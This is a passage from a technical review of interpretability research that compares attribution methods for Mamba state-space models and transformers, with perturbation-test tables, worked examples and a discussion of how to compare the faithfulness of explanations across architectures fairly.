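If selection has a relevance of −0.5 in some block, it is tempting to conclude that the logit would be 0.5 higher without it. Kakati and Puhan tested such predictions directly. They replaced one mechanism in one block with its values from the reference run, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measured how far the logit fell. To remove memory, they computed each step from the reference run's previous state, so that differences between the runs could not build up over time. They then calculated the rank correlation between the relevance of the mechanism and the measured drop:

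| Mechanism | Noise reference | Average colour | Blurred picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent content | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Skip | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The predictions are weak for content and useless for selection, which is the part that MambaLIFT adds to fixed-coefficient methods. Separating the coefficients helps only a little. With noise references, the correlation is 0.25 for the step size alone, 0.13 for $b_t$ and −0.16 for $C_t$.

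With noise references, removing memory from all the blocks at once raised the logit by 29% of the logit difference. One would expect a fall, because memory accounts for 30% of that difference. With the blurred reference, memory's share was 56%, and removing it lowered the logit by only 15%.

These mismatches arise when changes are large enough to interact, not from a mistake in the calculation. When Kakati and Puhan made the reference almost identical to the picture, relevance and measured effects agreed to within 0.14%. In the example with all tokens blank in the reference, the decay has a relevance of −0.64. Putting only the decay back to 0.9 would raise the output from 1.3 to 2.58, an effect of −1.28. The relevance is half the effect because the rule assigned the other half to token 1. In a deep network, later layers also respond to the altered values, and the effects of several replacements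 no longer sum to their combined effect. The effect of replacing a whole scan branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of replacing its parts.

The interventions are also an imperfect standard, because combining the content of a photograph with selection coefficients from random noise puts the network in a state it never encountered in training. Perturbation tests have the same problem. Still, the disagreement is too large to treat the shares as estimates of what each mechanism does. Kakati and Puhan accept this. They describe the split as a way of accounting for the logit difference and make no claim about causes.

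It is also unclear how far the results carry over to a standard Mamba block. The VMamba models in these experiments have one state coordinate per channel and no output gate, so the experiments don't test cancellation between coordinates or how much relevance a gate should get. The method is also slow, partly because it uses double-precision arithmetic. With four references in one batch, it took 3.2 seconds to explain a picture on VMamba-T, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

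## Which method is most faithful on the same Mamba model?

In perturbation tests on the same Mamba models, MambaLRP does clearly better than rollout and Mamba-Attribution when both use the scan-only matrix. The comparison with newer methods is less certain. MambaLIFT does slightly better on one family of image classifiers, READ is sometimes better at ranking video frames, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of MambaLRP against the full-block matrix. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who developed one of the competing methods, and some rankings depend on details such as what replaces a masked pixel.

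### Text and image classifiers

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. Two of these are the SST-2 film reviews and Medical BIOS, where the model identifies a medical occupation from a short biography. The others are SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and Emotion, a collection of tweets that express one of six emotions. For images they used Vim-S, a small Vision Mamba trained on ImageNet. They masked each input in steps of 10%. These are the perturbation gaps for the largest language model and for Vim-S:

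| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
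| Plain LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Plain LRP uses the normalisation rule but none of the three rules for Mamba's own components.

MambaLRP also had the largest gap with the two smaller language models on all four datasets. The results include no error margins, but the random rankings give a rough idea of the noise. Their largest deviation from zero was −0.106, for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on SST-2. MambaLRP's leads with the two larger models are all bigger than that.

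Plain LRP did surprisingly well on text, beating Mamba-Attribution in seven of eight comparisons with the two larger models. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model on Emotion, the gap was −0.41 for Gradient × Input, 5.20 for plain LRP and 5.40 for MambaLRP, so the normalisation rule seems to account for almost all of MambaLRP's improvement over Gradient × Input. MambaLRP improved on plain LRP by much more on ImageNet.

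Results for one model size don't necessarily carry over to another. With the smallest model, SmoothGrad had a gap of 1.377 on SST-2, better than Mamba-Attribution's 1.190. With the larger models, its gap was negative, so its rankings were worse than random.

The comparison with the matrix methods has two weaknesses. For Vim-S, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the original code for rollout and Mamba-Attribution. No such code was available for language models, so they wrote their own and took the scores from the last token's row. Any mistake or poor choice in that code would have made MambaLRP look better. More seriously, they tested only the scan-only matrix, though they cite the paper that introduced the full-block matrix.

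### How much does the full-block matrix help?

Wolf and colleagues compared the two matrices on a small Vision Mamba and ImageNet. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and calculated the area under the curve of the classifier's accuracy, in percent. The last column subtracts one area from the other, as in the perturbation gap:

| Recipe | Matrix | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
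|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Scan-only | 17.27 | 34.03 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention | Full-block | 13.26 | 47.71 | 34.4 |
| Rollout | Scan-only | 18.81 | 41.86 | 23.1 |
| Rollout | Full-block | 12.83 | 50.04 | 37.2 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Scan-only | 16.62 | 39.63 | 23.0 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Full-block | 11.35 | 51.31 | 40.0 |

The choice of matrix matters more here than the method for combining channels and layers. Raw attention, the crudest method, does better with the full-block matrix than Mamba-Attribution does with the scan-only matrix.

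These results make the missing comparison between full-block Mamba-Attribution and MambaLRP more important. Switching to the full-block matrix multiplied Mamba-Attribution's difference by 1.74. In the test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, MambaLRP's gap on ImageNet was 1.76 times that of scan-only Mamba-Attribution. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, since one is based on accuracy and the other on logits, but they suggest that the full-block version could come close to MambaLRP or match it. Both groups have published their code, so this would be fairly easy to test.

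For language, Wolf and colleagues used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and pretrained Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters. In the activation test, they added words back from most to least relevant. In the pruning test, they removed the least relevant words first and measured the mean squared error in the output. Both scores are areas under a curve. The attributions come from Mamba-Attribution.

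| Matrix | Activation, 1.3B | Activation, 2.8B | Pruning, 1.3B | Pruning, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-only | 0.915 | 0.918 | 1.765 | 1.239 |
| Full-block | 0.934 | 0.939 | 1.588 | 1.082 |

According to the paper's caption, lower is better for activation and higher is better for pruning, but the arrow beside the activation score points the other way. The caption is wrong, given how the scores are defined. With a good ranking, the first few words should restore most of the output, giving a high activation score, and removing irrelevant words should hardly change the output, giving a low pruning error. The full-block matrix is therefore better in all four comparisons, by about 2% for activation and 10–13% for pruning.

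The activation and pruning tests overlap because adding the top three words out of ten leaves the same text as removing the bottom seven. Both therefore measure whether the top-ranked words are sufficient for the prediction, but not what happens when those words are missing.

Wolf and colleagues also ran a more practical test with AMPLIFY, a technique that uses attributions to write better prompts. Prompts based on the full-block matrix gave higher accuracy than prompts based on the scan-only matrix in five of six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was 1.2 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. The attributions came from a Mamba model with 790 million parameters and the prompts went to larger models, so the attributions could improve accuracy without explaining what the larger models do.

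### MambaLIFT and MambaLRP on VMamba

Kakati and Puhan ran the most careful comparison of attribution methods on images. They chose the settings for MambaLIFT and MambaLRP on 1,000 calibration images, then measured perturbation gaps on 1,000 others. They used two sizes of VMamba and replaced pixels with the average colour of the training data.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
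| Integrated Gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Plain LRP | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT leads MambaLRP by 0.28 on VMamba-T (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) and by 0.09 on VMamba-B (0.03 to 0.16). Both leads are statistically significant but small compared with the gap between these two methods and the rest.

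On VMamba-B, MambaLIFT's lead comes from only one of the two curves. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, a lower area under the curve is better, and MambaLIFT scores 3.85 against 4.00 for MambaLRP, so it is better at finding pixels whose removal damages the prediction. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a higher area is better, and MambaLRP scores 7.72 against 7.66 for MambaLIFT, so it is slightly better at finding pixels that are enough to preserve the prediction. On VMamba-T, MambaLIFT is better on both curves.

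The tests rank pixels by the absolute value of their relevance. A pixel with strong evidence against the class is therefore removed early in the most-relevant-first run, even though removing it should raise the logit. Ranking by signed relevance might give different gaps.

The choice of propagation rule in VMamba's convolutions made much more difference than the choice between the two methods. On the calibration pictures, MambaLRP had a gap of only 1.89 with the basic rule and 3.85 with the γ-rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found almost no difference between these rules on Vim-S, so a researcher could reasonably have kept the basic rule for VMamba. MambaLRP would then have scored lower than Integrated Gradients with noise references, which had a gap of 2.52 on the same pictures.

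Integrated Gradients is just as sensitive to its reference input. Its gap on VMamba-T is six times as large with noise references as with the average-colour reference. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report which reference they used. Integrated Gradients might have scored much better on Vim-S with noise references, though probably not well enough to beat MambaLRP.

### Ranking the parts of a video

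Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with MambaLRP, Integrated Gradients and Layer-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with their gradients. They used three sizes of VideoMamba and three datasets. Something-Something v2 contains clips of people handling objects, Kinetics-400 contains human actions, and COIN contains instructional videos. (Many COIN videos are no longer online, so the tests use at most 706 of its clips.)

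Their measure is the area under the curve when the most relevant parts return first, minus the area when those parts disappear first. Returning the most relevant parts first is again equivalent to removing the least relevant first, so this is essentially the perturbation gap, but in class probabilities instead of logits. They calculated it for whole frames, for patches within each frame, and for all patches of the clip together. The table gives results for the middle-sized model, with whole frames on the left and all patches together on the right:

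| Method | Frames, Something-Something | Frames, Kinetics | Frames, COIN | All patches, Something-Something | All patches, Kinetics | All patches, COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
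| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |

When all patches are ranked together, MambaLRP does best on every dataset at every model size. It also does best at ranking patches within frames in the middle-sized model, with gaps of 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 for READ. READ ranks whole frames better than MambaLRP on Kinetics-400 and COIN with the two larger models, but worse with the smallest one. On Something-Something v2, MambaLRP ranks whole frames better at all three sizes.

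This is good evidence for MambaLRP because it comes from Trędowicz and colleagues, who developed the rival method READ. READ may have had a slight advantage, since they tuned it with the same test and apparently on the same clips. The advantage can't have been large, because several settings they rejected scored higher than the one they kept.

They also checked whether the scores pick out the right part of the video. COIN marks when each step of a task takes place, and READ's highest-scoring frame fell within the marked step in 53–59% of clips. MambaLRP's did so in 47–50%, no better than random scores at 44–52%. Results were mixed on Something-Something v2, where annotators have drawn boxes around hands and objects. MambaLRP's highest-scoring patch was inside a box in 89–90% of frames, compared with 81–84% for READ, but READ placed more of its positive relevance inside the boxes (86–89% against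 81–83%). A fixed map that always highlights the centre of the picture hit a box 70% of the time, so a high hit rate on this test is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Is the preference for the first frame a mistake?

Trędowicz and colleagues found that Layer-CAM, MambaLRP and Integrated Gradients give the first frame the highest score suspiciously often. On Kinetics-400 with the middle-sized model, the first frame scored highest in 87% of clips for Layer-CAM, 67% for MambaLRP, 28% for READ and 15% for Integrated Gradients, compared with 6% expected by chance. The three methods other than READ exceeded chance in all nine combinations of dataset and model size, but READ did so only on Kinetics-400.

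The likely cause is the order of the scan. VideoMamba's backward scan reaches the first frame last, just before the position that the classifier reads, so that frame's contributions have decayed the least. Trędowicz and colleagues also ran the methods on clips of pure noise, which contain no evidence for any class. The correlation between a frame's score and its position was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ with the Something-Something v2 model, and −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ with the Kinetics-400 model.

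This shows that MambaLRP's scores depend on position, but the model's output may too. If VideoMamba relies more on the first frame because less of it has decayed, a faithful explanation should give that frame a higher score. Replacing single frames of the noise clips and measuring the change in output would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test. READ also corrects for how much of each frame could have reached the classifier, which reduces the scores' dependence on position by design.

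The results on Something-Something v2 suggest that MambaLRP's preference for the first frame isn't simply a mistake. With the middle-sized model, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 36% of clips and READ did so in 7%, yet MambaLRP's ranking of frames did better in the perturbation test.

### Comparisons by other groups

Independent evidence is scarce. *Less is More* (2025) tests a method that treats the model as a black box on two image classifiers, Vision Mamba and MambaVision. The method improved on RISE, an older black-box method that uses random masks, by about 59% when removing the most relevant regions and by 25–30% when adding them. The comparisons above don't include RISE, so we can't tell from these figures how the new method would compare with MambaLRP.

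Pitorro and Treviso tested MambaLRP and the scan-only matrix on their string-copying task. They had developed LaTIM, but had no obvious stake in which of the older methods did better. For Mamba-1, the ranking was the reverse of the one in the perturbation tests:

| Method | Recall | Average precision | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
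| Raw attention | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ℓ2 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

Here the area under the curve is the probability that a correct pair of tokens scores higher than an incorrect pair, so random scores would give 0.5. MambaLRP is below that, but its recall, the share of correct pairs among the top-ranked ones, is about the same as for the matrix methods. It therefore does about as well as they do at the top of the ranking and worse further down. Negative scores may be part of the reason, since a correct token with a negative score ranks below every irrelevant token with a score of zero.

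This test has the advantage of needing no masking, but it assumes that each copied token should depend only on its original and the immediate neighbours. A model might also use other tokens to work out its place in the string. MambaLRP traces the output through all the layers, so it could correctly assign some relevance to those tokens, which would count as an error here. I am wary of concluding from this one task that MambaLRP is unfaithful, but the result is a reason to test it on more tasks with known answers.

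### The effect of the replacement

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly disappeared when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the picture instead of the average colour. The 95% confidence interval for the lead was 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B. Kakati and Puhan had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.10 as unimportant. On VMamba-T they could rule out that MambaLIFT was worse by more than that (non-inferiority), and on VMamba-B they could rule out a larger difference in either direction (equivalence). MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients with noise references was about 1 or more with both replacements, so the large differences seem to depend much less on the choice of replacement than the small ones do.

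*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found a similar problem in other architectures. It compared nine ways of replacing removed pixels, using a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a vision transformer. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking of attribution methods depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. Rankings were more stable when the most relevant pixels were restored first, particularly for the ResNet50. If the same is true of VMamba, there is more reason to doubt MambaLIFT's lead on VMamba-B, because that lead comes entirely from the test that removes the most relevant pixels first.

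A sequence model also allows tokens to be deleted instead of replaced, which Trędowicz and colleagues did in a second version of their test. Only the remaining tokens enter the scan, so a deleted token can't update the state, whereas a masked one still does. But deletion has side effects too, because it shortens the sequence and makes the convolution mix tokens that were originally further apart.

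The two versions of the test can give opposite results on whether a change improves a method. On Kinetics-400, weakening READ's penalty for disagreement between blocks or channels improved the ranking of patches within frames when masked patches were set to the clip's average value (a standardised difference of +2.7), but worsened it when the patches were deleted (−6.6). Across all 54 combinations of dataset, model size, level and test version, the average ranks of READ and MambaLRP were not significantly different.

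Neither Rezaei Jafari and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues report repeating their language tests with a different replacement for the masked words, so we don't know how much their rankings depend on that choice.

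## Are these explanations as faithful as those for transformers?

In every published test of the two on ImageNet, a small Vision Mamba gets better scores than a vision transformer of similar size with the full-block matrix, but worse scores with the scan-only matrix and the strongest attribution method. These results don't show that either architecture is easier to explain faithfully, because the scores also depend on how each model responds to damaged inputs. The transformer's scores also come from a method published in 2021, and apparently no test has compared a newer transformer method with a Mamba method under the same conditions.

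### Vision Mamba against a vision transformer

Ali and colleagues compared a small Vision Mamba with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, using raw attention and rollout for both. For class-specific maps, they used Mamba-Attribution for Vision Mamba and, for the transformer, the 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that they had adapted. Wolf and colleagues later added the full-block matrix and kept the same transformer scores. The table shows areas under the accuracy curve as patches are blacked out, followed by the overlap with the object's outline (mean intersection over union), all in percent:

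| Recipe | Test | Mamba, scan-only | Mamba, full-block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Most relevant first (lower is better) | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | Most relevant first | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Class-specific | Most relevant first | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Raw attention | Least relevant first (higher is better) | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | Least relevant first | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
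| Class-specific | Least relevant first | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Raw attention | Overlap (higher is better) | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | Overlap | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| Class-specific | Overlap | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

For class-specific maps, the transformer's score better than those from the scan-only matrix but worse than those from the full-block matrix on all three tests. Both matrices explain the same Vision Mamba network, so the reversal comes entirely from the explanation. With raw attention and rollout, the scan-only matrix does better than the transformer on the most-relevant-first test and on overlap but worse on the least-relevant-first test.

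The transformer methods didn't get a comparable improvement, as raw attention and rollout use only the attention weights, without the values or output projections. Another possible reason for the transformer's poor raw attention maps is that its tokens become more alike. In their preprint, Ali and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at different positions and found it lower in Vision Mamba than in the transformer throughout the network. If the vectors at two positions are nearly the same, a large weight on one of them is weak evidence about the image patch originally at that position. This explanation is a guess, since they didn't connect the measurement to the quality of the maps.

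Overlap is also a poor measure of faithfulness. In the ACL version, Ali and colleagues tested an LRP-based method, which they credit to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, on Vision Mamba. Its overlap was 50.0%, compared with 54.2% for scan-only Mamba-Attribution. Yet Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found a much larger perturbation gap on ImageNet for MambaLRP than for Mamba-Attribution. If overlap and perturbation tests can rank two methods for the same model in opposite orders, overlap can hardly establish which of two models has more faithful explanations.

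In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues matched the training more closely by fine-tuning DeiT-Small and the small Vision Mamba under identical conditions on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs of everyday objects. They then compared the maps with the objects' outlines. Vision Mamba's maps had an average overlap of 52.1%, compared with 36.0% for the transformer's. However, Vision Mamba's maps came from Mamba-Attribution and the transformer's from class activation maps, a simpler method. With ToCo, which adds training steps designed for this task, the same transformer reached 61.1%. Changing the method therefore raised the transformer's score by 25 points, more than the 16-point gap between the two models. The results also varied widely between classes, with Vision Mamba far ahead on aeroplanes (77.3% against 17.5%) but far behind on dogs (20.8% against 55.3%).

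### Film reviews and science questions

For text, Ali and colleagues compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with BERT. Both were fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews and were similarly accurate. (They call the transformer BERT-large, but the model they link to is the smaller BERT-base.) In the activation and pruning tests, they used unknown-word tokens in place of the missing words.

They judged Mamba-Attribution about as good as the transformer method and occasionally better. But they plotted the two models separately, because the logits are on different scales and the models react differently to random changes in the text. Each plot includes a curve for a random ranking, which the ImageNet results lack. Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with the full-block matrix, which improved Mamba's curves. They also found that explanations for RWKV did about as well as those for Mamba and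 BERT.

BERT and Mamba are hard to compare fairly on this test because BERT was trained to fill in masked words, whereas Mamba was trained to predict the next token of intact text. BERT may therefore handle missing words better, regardless of how faithful its explanations are.

Pythia, a family of transformer language models, is a better match. Gu and Dao trained their Mamba models on the same dataset as Pythia, with the same tokenizer and number of tokens. Ali and colleagues tested both families on the ARC-Easy science questions, and the table adds the full-block results from Wolf and colleagues:

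| Model | Parameters | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, scan-only | 130 million | 0.872 | 2.456 |
| Mamba-2, scan-only | 790 million | 0.885 | 2.103 |
| Mamba, scan-only | 1.3 billion | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| Mamba, full-block | 1.3 billion | 0.934 | 1.588 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.909 | 1.832 |
| Mamba, scan-only | 2.8 billion | 0.918 | 1.239 |
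| Mamba, full-block | 2.8 billion | 0.939 | 1.082 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 0.920 | 1.255 |

At equal size, Mamba does better than Pythia in three of four comparisons with the scan-only matrix and in all four with the full-block matrix. The scan-only differences are at most 0.07, though, while doubling Pythia's parameters lowers the pruning error by 0.58. The larger model's error is probably lower because its output changes less when words are removed. The method is unlikely to become so much more faithful just because the model is bigger. Ali and colleagues themselves attribute the lower scores for Mamba-2 to the smaller models' weaker performance.

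Which model does better also depends on whether the models are matched by size or by accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Mamba performs as well as transformers twice its size. If the same is true of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba, its match in accuracy is the larger Pythia. That Pythia does better than scan-only Mamba on both tests, and its pruning error is lower than even full-block Mamba's (1.255 against 1.588).

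### Why these scores don't rank architectures

In both versions of their paper, Ali and colleagues warn that the metrics are meant for comparing explanation methods on a single model, and that a better score doesn't mean that one model is more explainable than another. They include the transformer's scores to show that Mamba's maps are similarly useful.

The scores can mislead. Suppose two classifiers each get 80% of pictures right, and each picture has four patches that account for 40, 20, 12 and 8 points of that accuracy. The explanations for both models rank the patches in this order, which is the best possible ranking. In the robust model, blacking out a patch removes only that patch's points. In the fragile model, each black patch also halves the remaining accuracy, because the training data contained no black patches.

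| Accuracy after removing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, most relevant first | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Fragile, most relevant first | 80 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Robust, least relevant first | 80 | 72 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 53.0 |
| Fragile, least relevant first | 80 | 36 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Robust, random order (average) | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40.0 |
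| Fragile, random order (average) | 80 | 30 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 20.6 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the fragile model scores better than the robust one when the most relevant patches are removed first (16.5 against 27.0) and worse when the least relevant are removed first (24.0 against 53.0). On the most-relevant-first test, even a random ranking for the fragile model (20.6) beats the perfect ranking for the robust model. Subtracting one area from the other doesn't solve the problem, because the gap is 26 for the robust model and 7.5 for the fragile one.

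Ali and colleagues suspected that something similar happened on ImageNet. With raw attention and rollout, scan-only Vision Mamba had lower areas than the transformer on both tests, as in the example. They suggested that Vision Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and that blurring the patches instead would be worth trying.

The later full-block results make this explanation less convincing. When the patches that the full-block matrix ranks least relevant are removed, the same Vision Mamba keeps more of its accuracy than the transformer does, even though the patches are still blacked out. Much of the scan-only matrix's poor result on that test must therefore come from its rankings. Vision Mamba could still be either more or less fragile than the transformer, but nobody has published the curves for random rankings that would show which.

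The difference in the models' accuracy on intact pictures is a smaller concern. Ali and colleagues list their Vision Mamba at 26 million parameters and 80.5% accuracy, and DeiT-Small has about 22 million parameters and just under 80% accuracy, so all the accuracy curves start at nearly the same height.

Scores can differ just as much between two transformers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) tests five attribution methods, each in two versions, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The test replaces the most relevant sentences of the prompt first and measures how quickly the probability of the original response falls. All ten variants scored better on Qwen on both datasets for which the paper reports these two models side by side. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the best variant's area under the resulting curve was 0.230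 on Qwen and 0.307 on Llama, where lower is better. This may be only because Qwen's responses become improbable sooner when parts of the prompt are replaced. A difference of this size between Mamba and a transformer would therefore be weak evidence about the architectures.

### Newer methods for transformers

The transformer scores so far come from the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, or from the still older raw attention and rollout. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for the operations inside attention. As Lee and Millan Arias describe it, AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax. For one output $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, with weights $\alpha_j$ computed from scores $e_j$, the rules are

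$$R(\alpha_j) = R(v_j) = \frac{\alpha_j v_j}{2\,o}\,R(o), \qquad R(e_j) = e_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big).$$

Suppose the scores are 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are 4 and 2. The output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If the output's relevance is also 3.5, the values get 1.5 and 0.25, and so do the weights. The first score then gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.21, and the second gets 0. Most of the 1.75 that went to the weights is lost because the softmax rule is Gradient × Input, which doesn't conserve relevance through a softmax.

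MambaLRP, by contrast, gives no relevance to the selection coefficients, which determine a scan's weights. Testing AttnLRP against MambaLRP would therefore compare two views of what should receive relevance as well as two architectures. MambaLIFT does pass relevance to the coefficients, so it is closer to AttnLRP in this respect. AttnLRP and MambaLRP need similar amounts of compute, since both can run as a modified Gradient × Input in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP in this form to explain transformers that forecast time series.

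On ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias measured a perturbation gap of 1.46 for AttnLRP. Their own software, DynamicLRP, also scored 1.46 with similar rules, though they skipped the softmax for this model. AttnLRP scored far higher than the older gradient methods, Integrated Gradients (0.10) and Gradient × Input (−0.003). A random ranking scored −0.023. Lee and Millan Arias didn't test the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, so these results don't show how much AttnLRP would improve on it.

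The ratio of AttnLRP's 1.46 to the 4.715 that MambaLRP scored with Vision Mamba on ImageNet means very little, because the two studies used different models and pictures and altered the pictures in different ways. Lee and Millan Arias replaced patches with a blurred copy of the picture, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues set pixels to zero.

In question answering, Lee and Millan Arias checked whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer. With DynamicLRP, it did in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. They quote 94% for AttnLRP from its own paper. These figures are impressive, but they measure agreement with the answer in the text. A model may also depend on words in the question or elsewhere in the passage, and the test counts it as a miss when one of those words scores highest.

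*Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes that LRP for transformers should also assign relevance to positional information. Mamba language models don't add position encodings to their tokens. Distance instead affects their outputs through the decays, which most of the methods for Mamba hold constant.

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, addresses a different problem, which is that when a language model writes out its reasoning, a prompt sentence can affect the final answer through the intermediate steps. Suppose the first generated sentence depends entirely on prompt sentence A, and the final answer depends half on that generated sentence and half on prompt sentence B. Counting only direct influence on the answer gives B a score of 0.5 and A a score of 0. CAGE also counts A's influence through the generated sentence, so A and B each score 0.5. CAGE works much like rollout, but it tracks influence across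 generated sentences instead of layers, and its influences are never negative and always sum to one.

In Walker and Ewetz's deletion tests, CAGE improved every method they combined it with, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on a set of maths problems. They deleted sentences only in order from most to least relevant, so the tests measure comprehensiveness but not sufficiency. CAGE needs only attribution scores for each generated token, so it should also work with MambaLRP, but they tested it only on Llama and Qwen models.

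The strongest recent results concern internal components more than input tokens. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to learn a score for each component, such as an attention head. At each training step, the method keeps a random number of components and replaces the rest, more or less completely, with their values on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model still favours its original answer. This produces one ranking of components for a whole task rather than an explanation of a single prediction.

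Their method ranks first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It also did significantly better than AttnLRP in their own tests on the benchmark's public data. The score is the area under a curve that shows how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains as more components are kept. The full model counts as 1, but part of a network can favor the right answer more strongly than the whole, so scores can be well above 1. A random ranking gets about 0.25, as Arora and colleagues point out, so a positive score on such a test may mean nothing.

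None of these newer methods seems to have been compared with a Mamba method under the same protocol. DynamicLRP comes closest in principle because it also covers Mamba's operations, but its faithfulness tests don't include a Mamba model. DeltaTrace explains recurrent and attention layers within the same hybrid model, which avoids some of the difficulties of comparing two models but doesn't show how faithful explanations of a pure Mamba model are.

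### What a fair comparison needs

Matching the models is hard because if one architecture learns more from the same data, two models of equal size won't be equally accurate. A better test would include several sizes of each and compare their faithfulness scores both at equal size and at equal accuracy. Mamba and Pythia are well suited to this because they share the same training data and tokenizer.

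The explanation methods should match too. One could hold the coefficients constant in both models, using MambaLRP for Mamba and the rules of Ali, Schnake and colleagues for the transformer. Running Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out on both would add a comparison that doesn't depend on rules written for either architecture. If Mamba's explanations were more faithful with every method, the advantage would be more likely to come from the model rather than the explanation method.

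Both models also need the same perturbations, ideally with more than one replacement for the missing patches or words, and a random ranking for each model. The random curve shows how fragile a model is, but subtracting it isn't enough. In the four-patch example, the perfect ranking improves on the random one by 13 points in the robust model and by only 4.1 in the fragile one when the most relevant patches go first. One can instead calculate how far a ranking gets from random towards the best possible:

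$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{random area} - \text{measured area}}{\text{random area} - \text{best area}}.$$

Both perfect rankings then score 1. In a real network the best order is unknown, though a search or a learned ranking could approximate it.

This correction is still incomplete. Suppose both explanations rank the two most important patches in the wrong order. The areas become 32 for the robust model and 19 for the fragile one, so the normalised scores are 0.62 and 0.39. This mistake worsens the fragile model's score more because that model loses most of its accuracy in the first few steps, where the mistake occurs.

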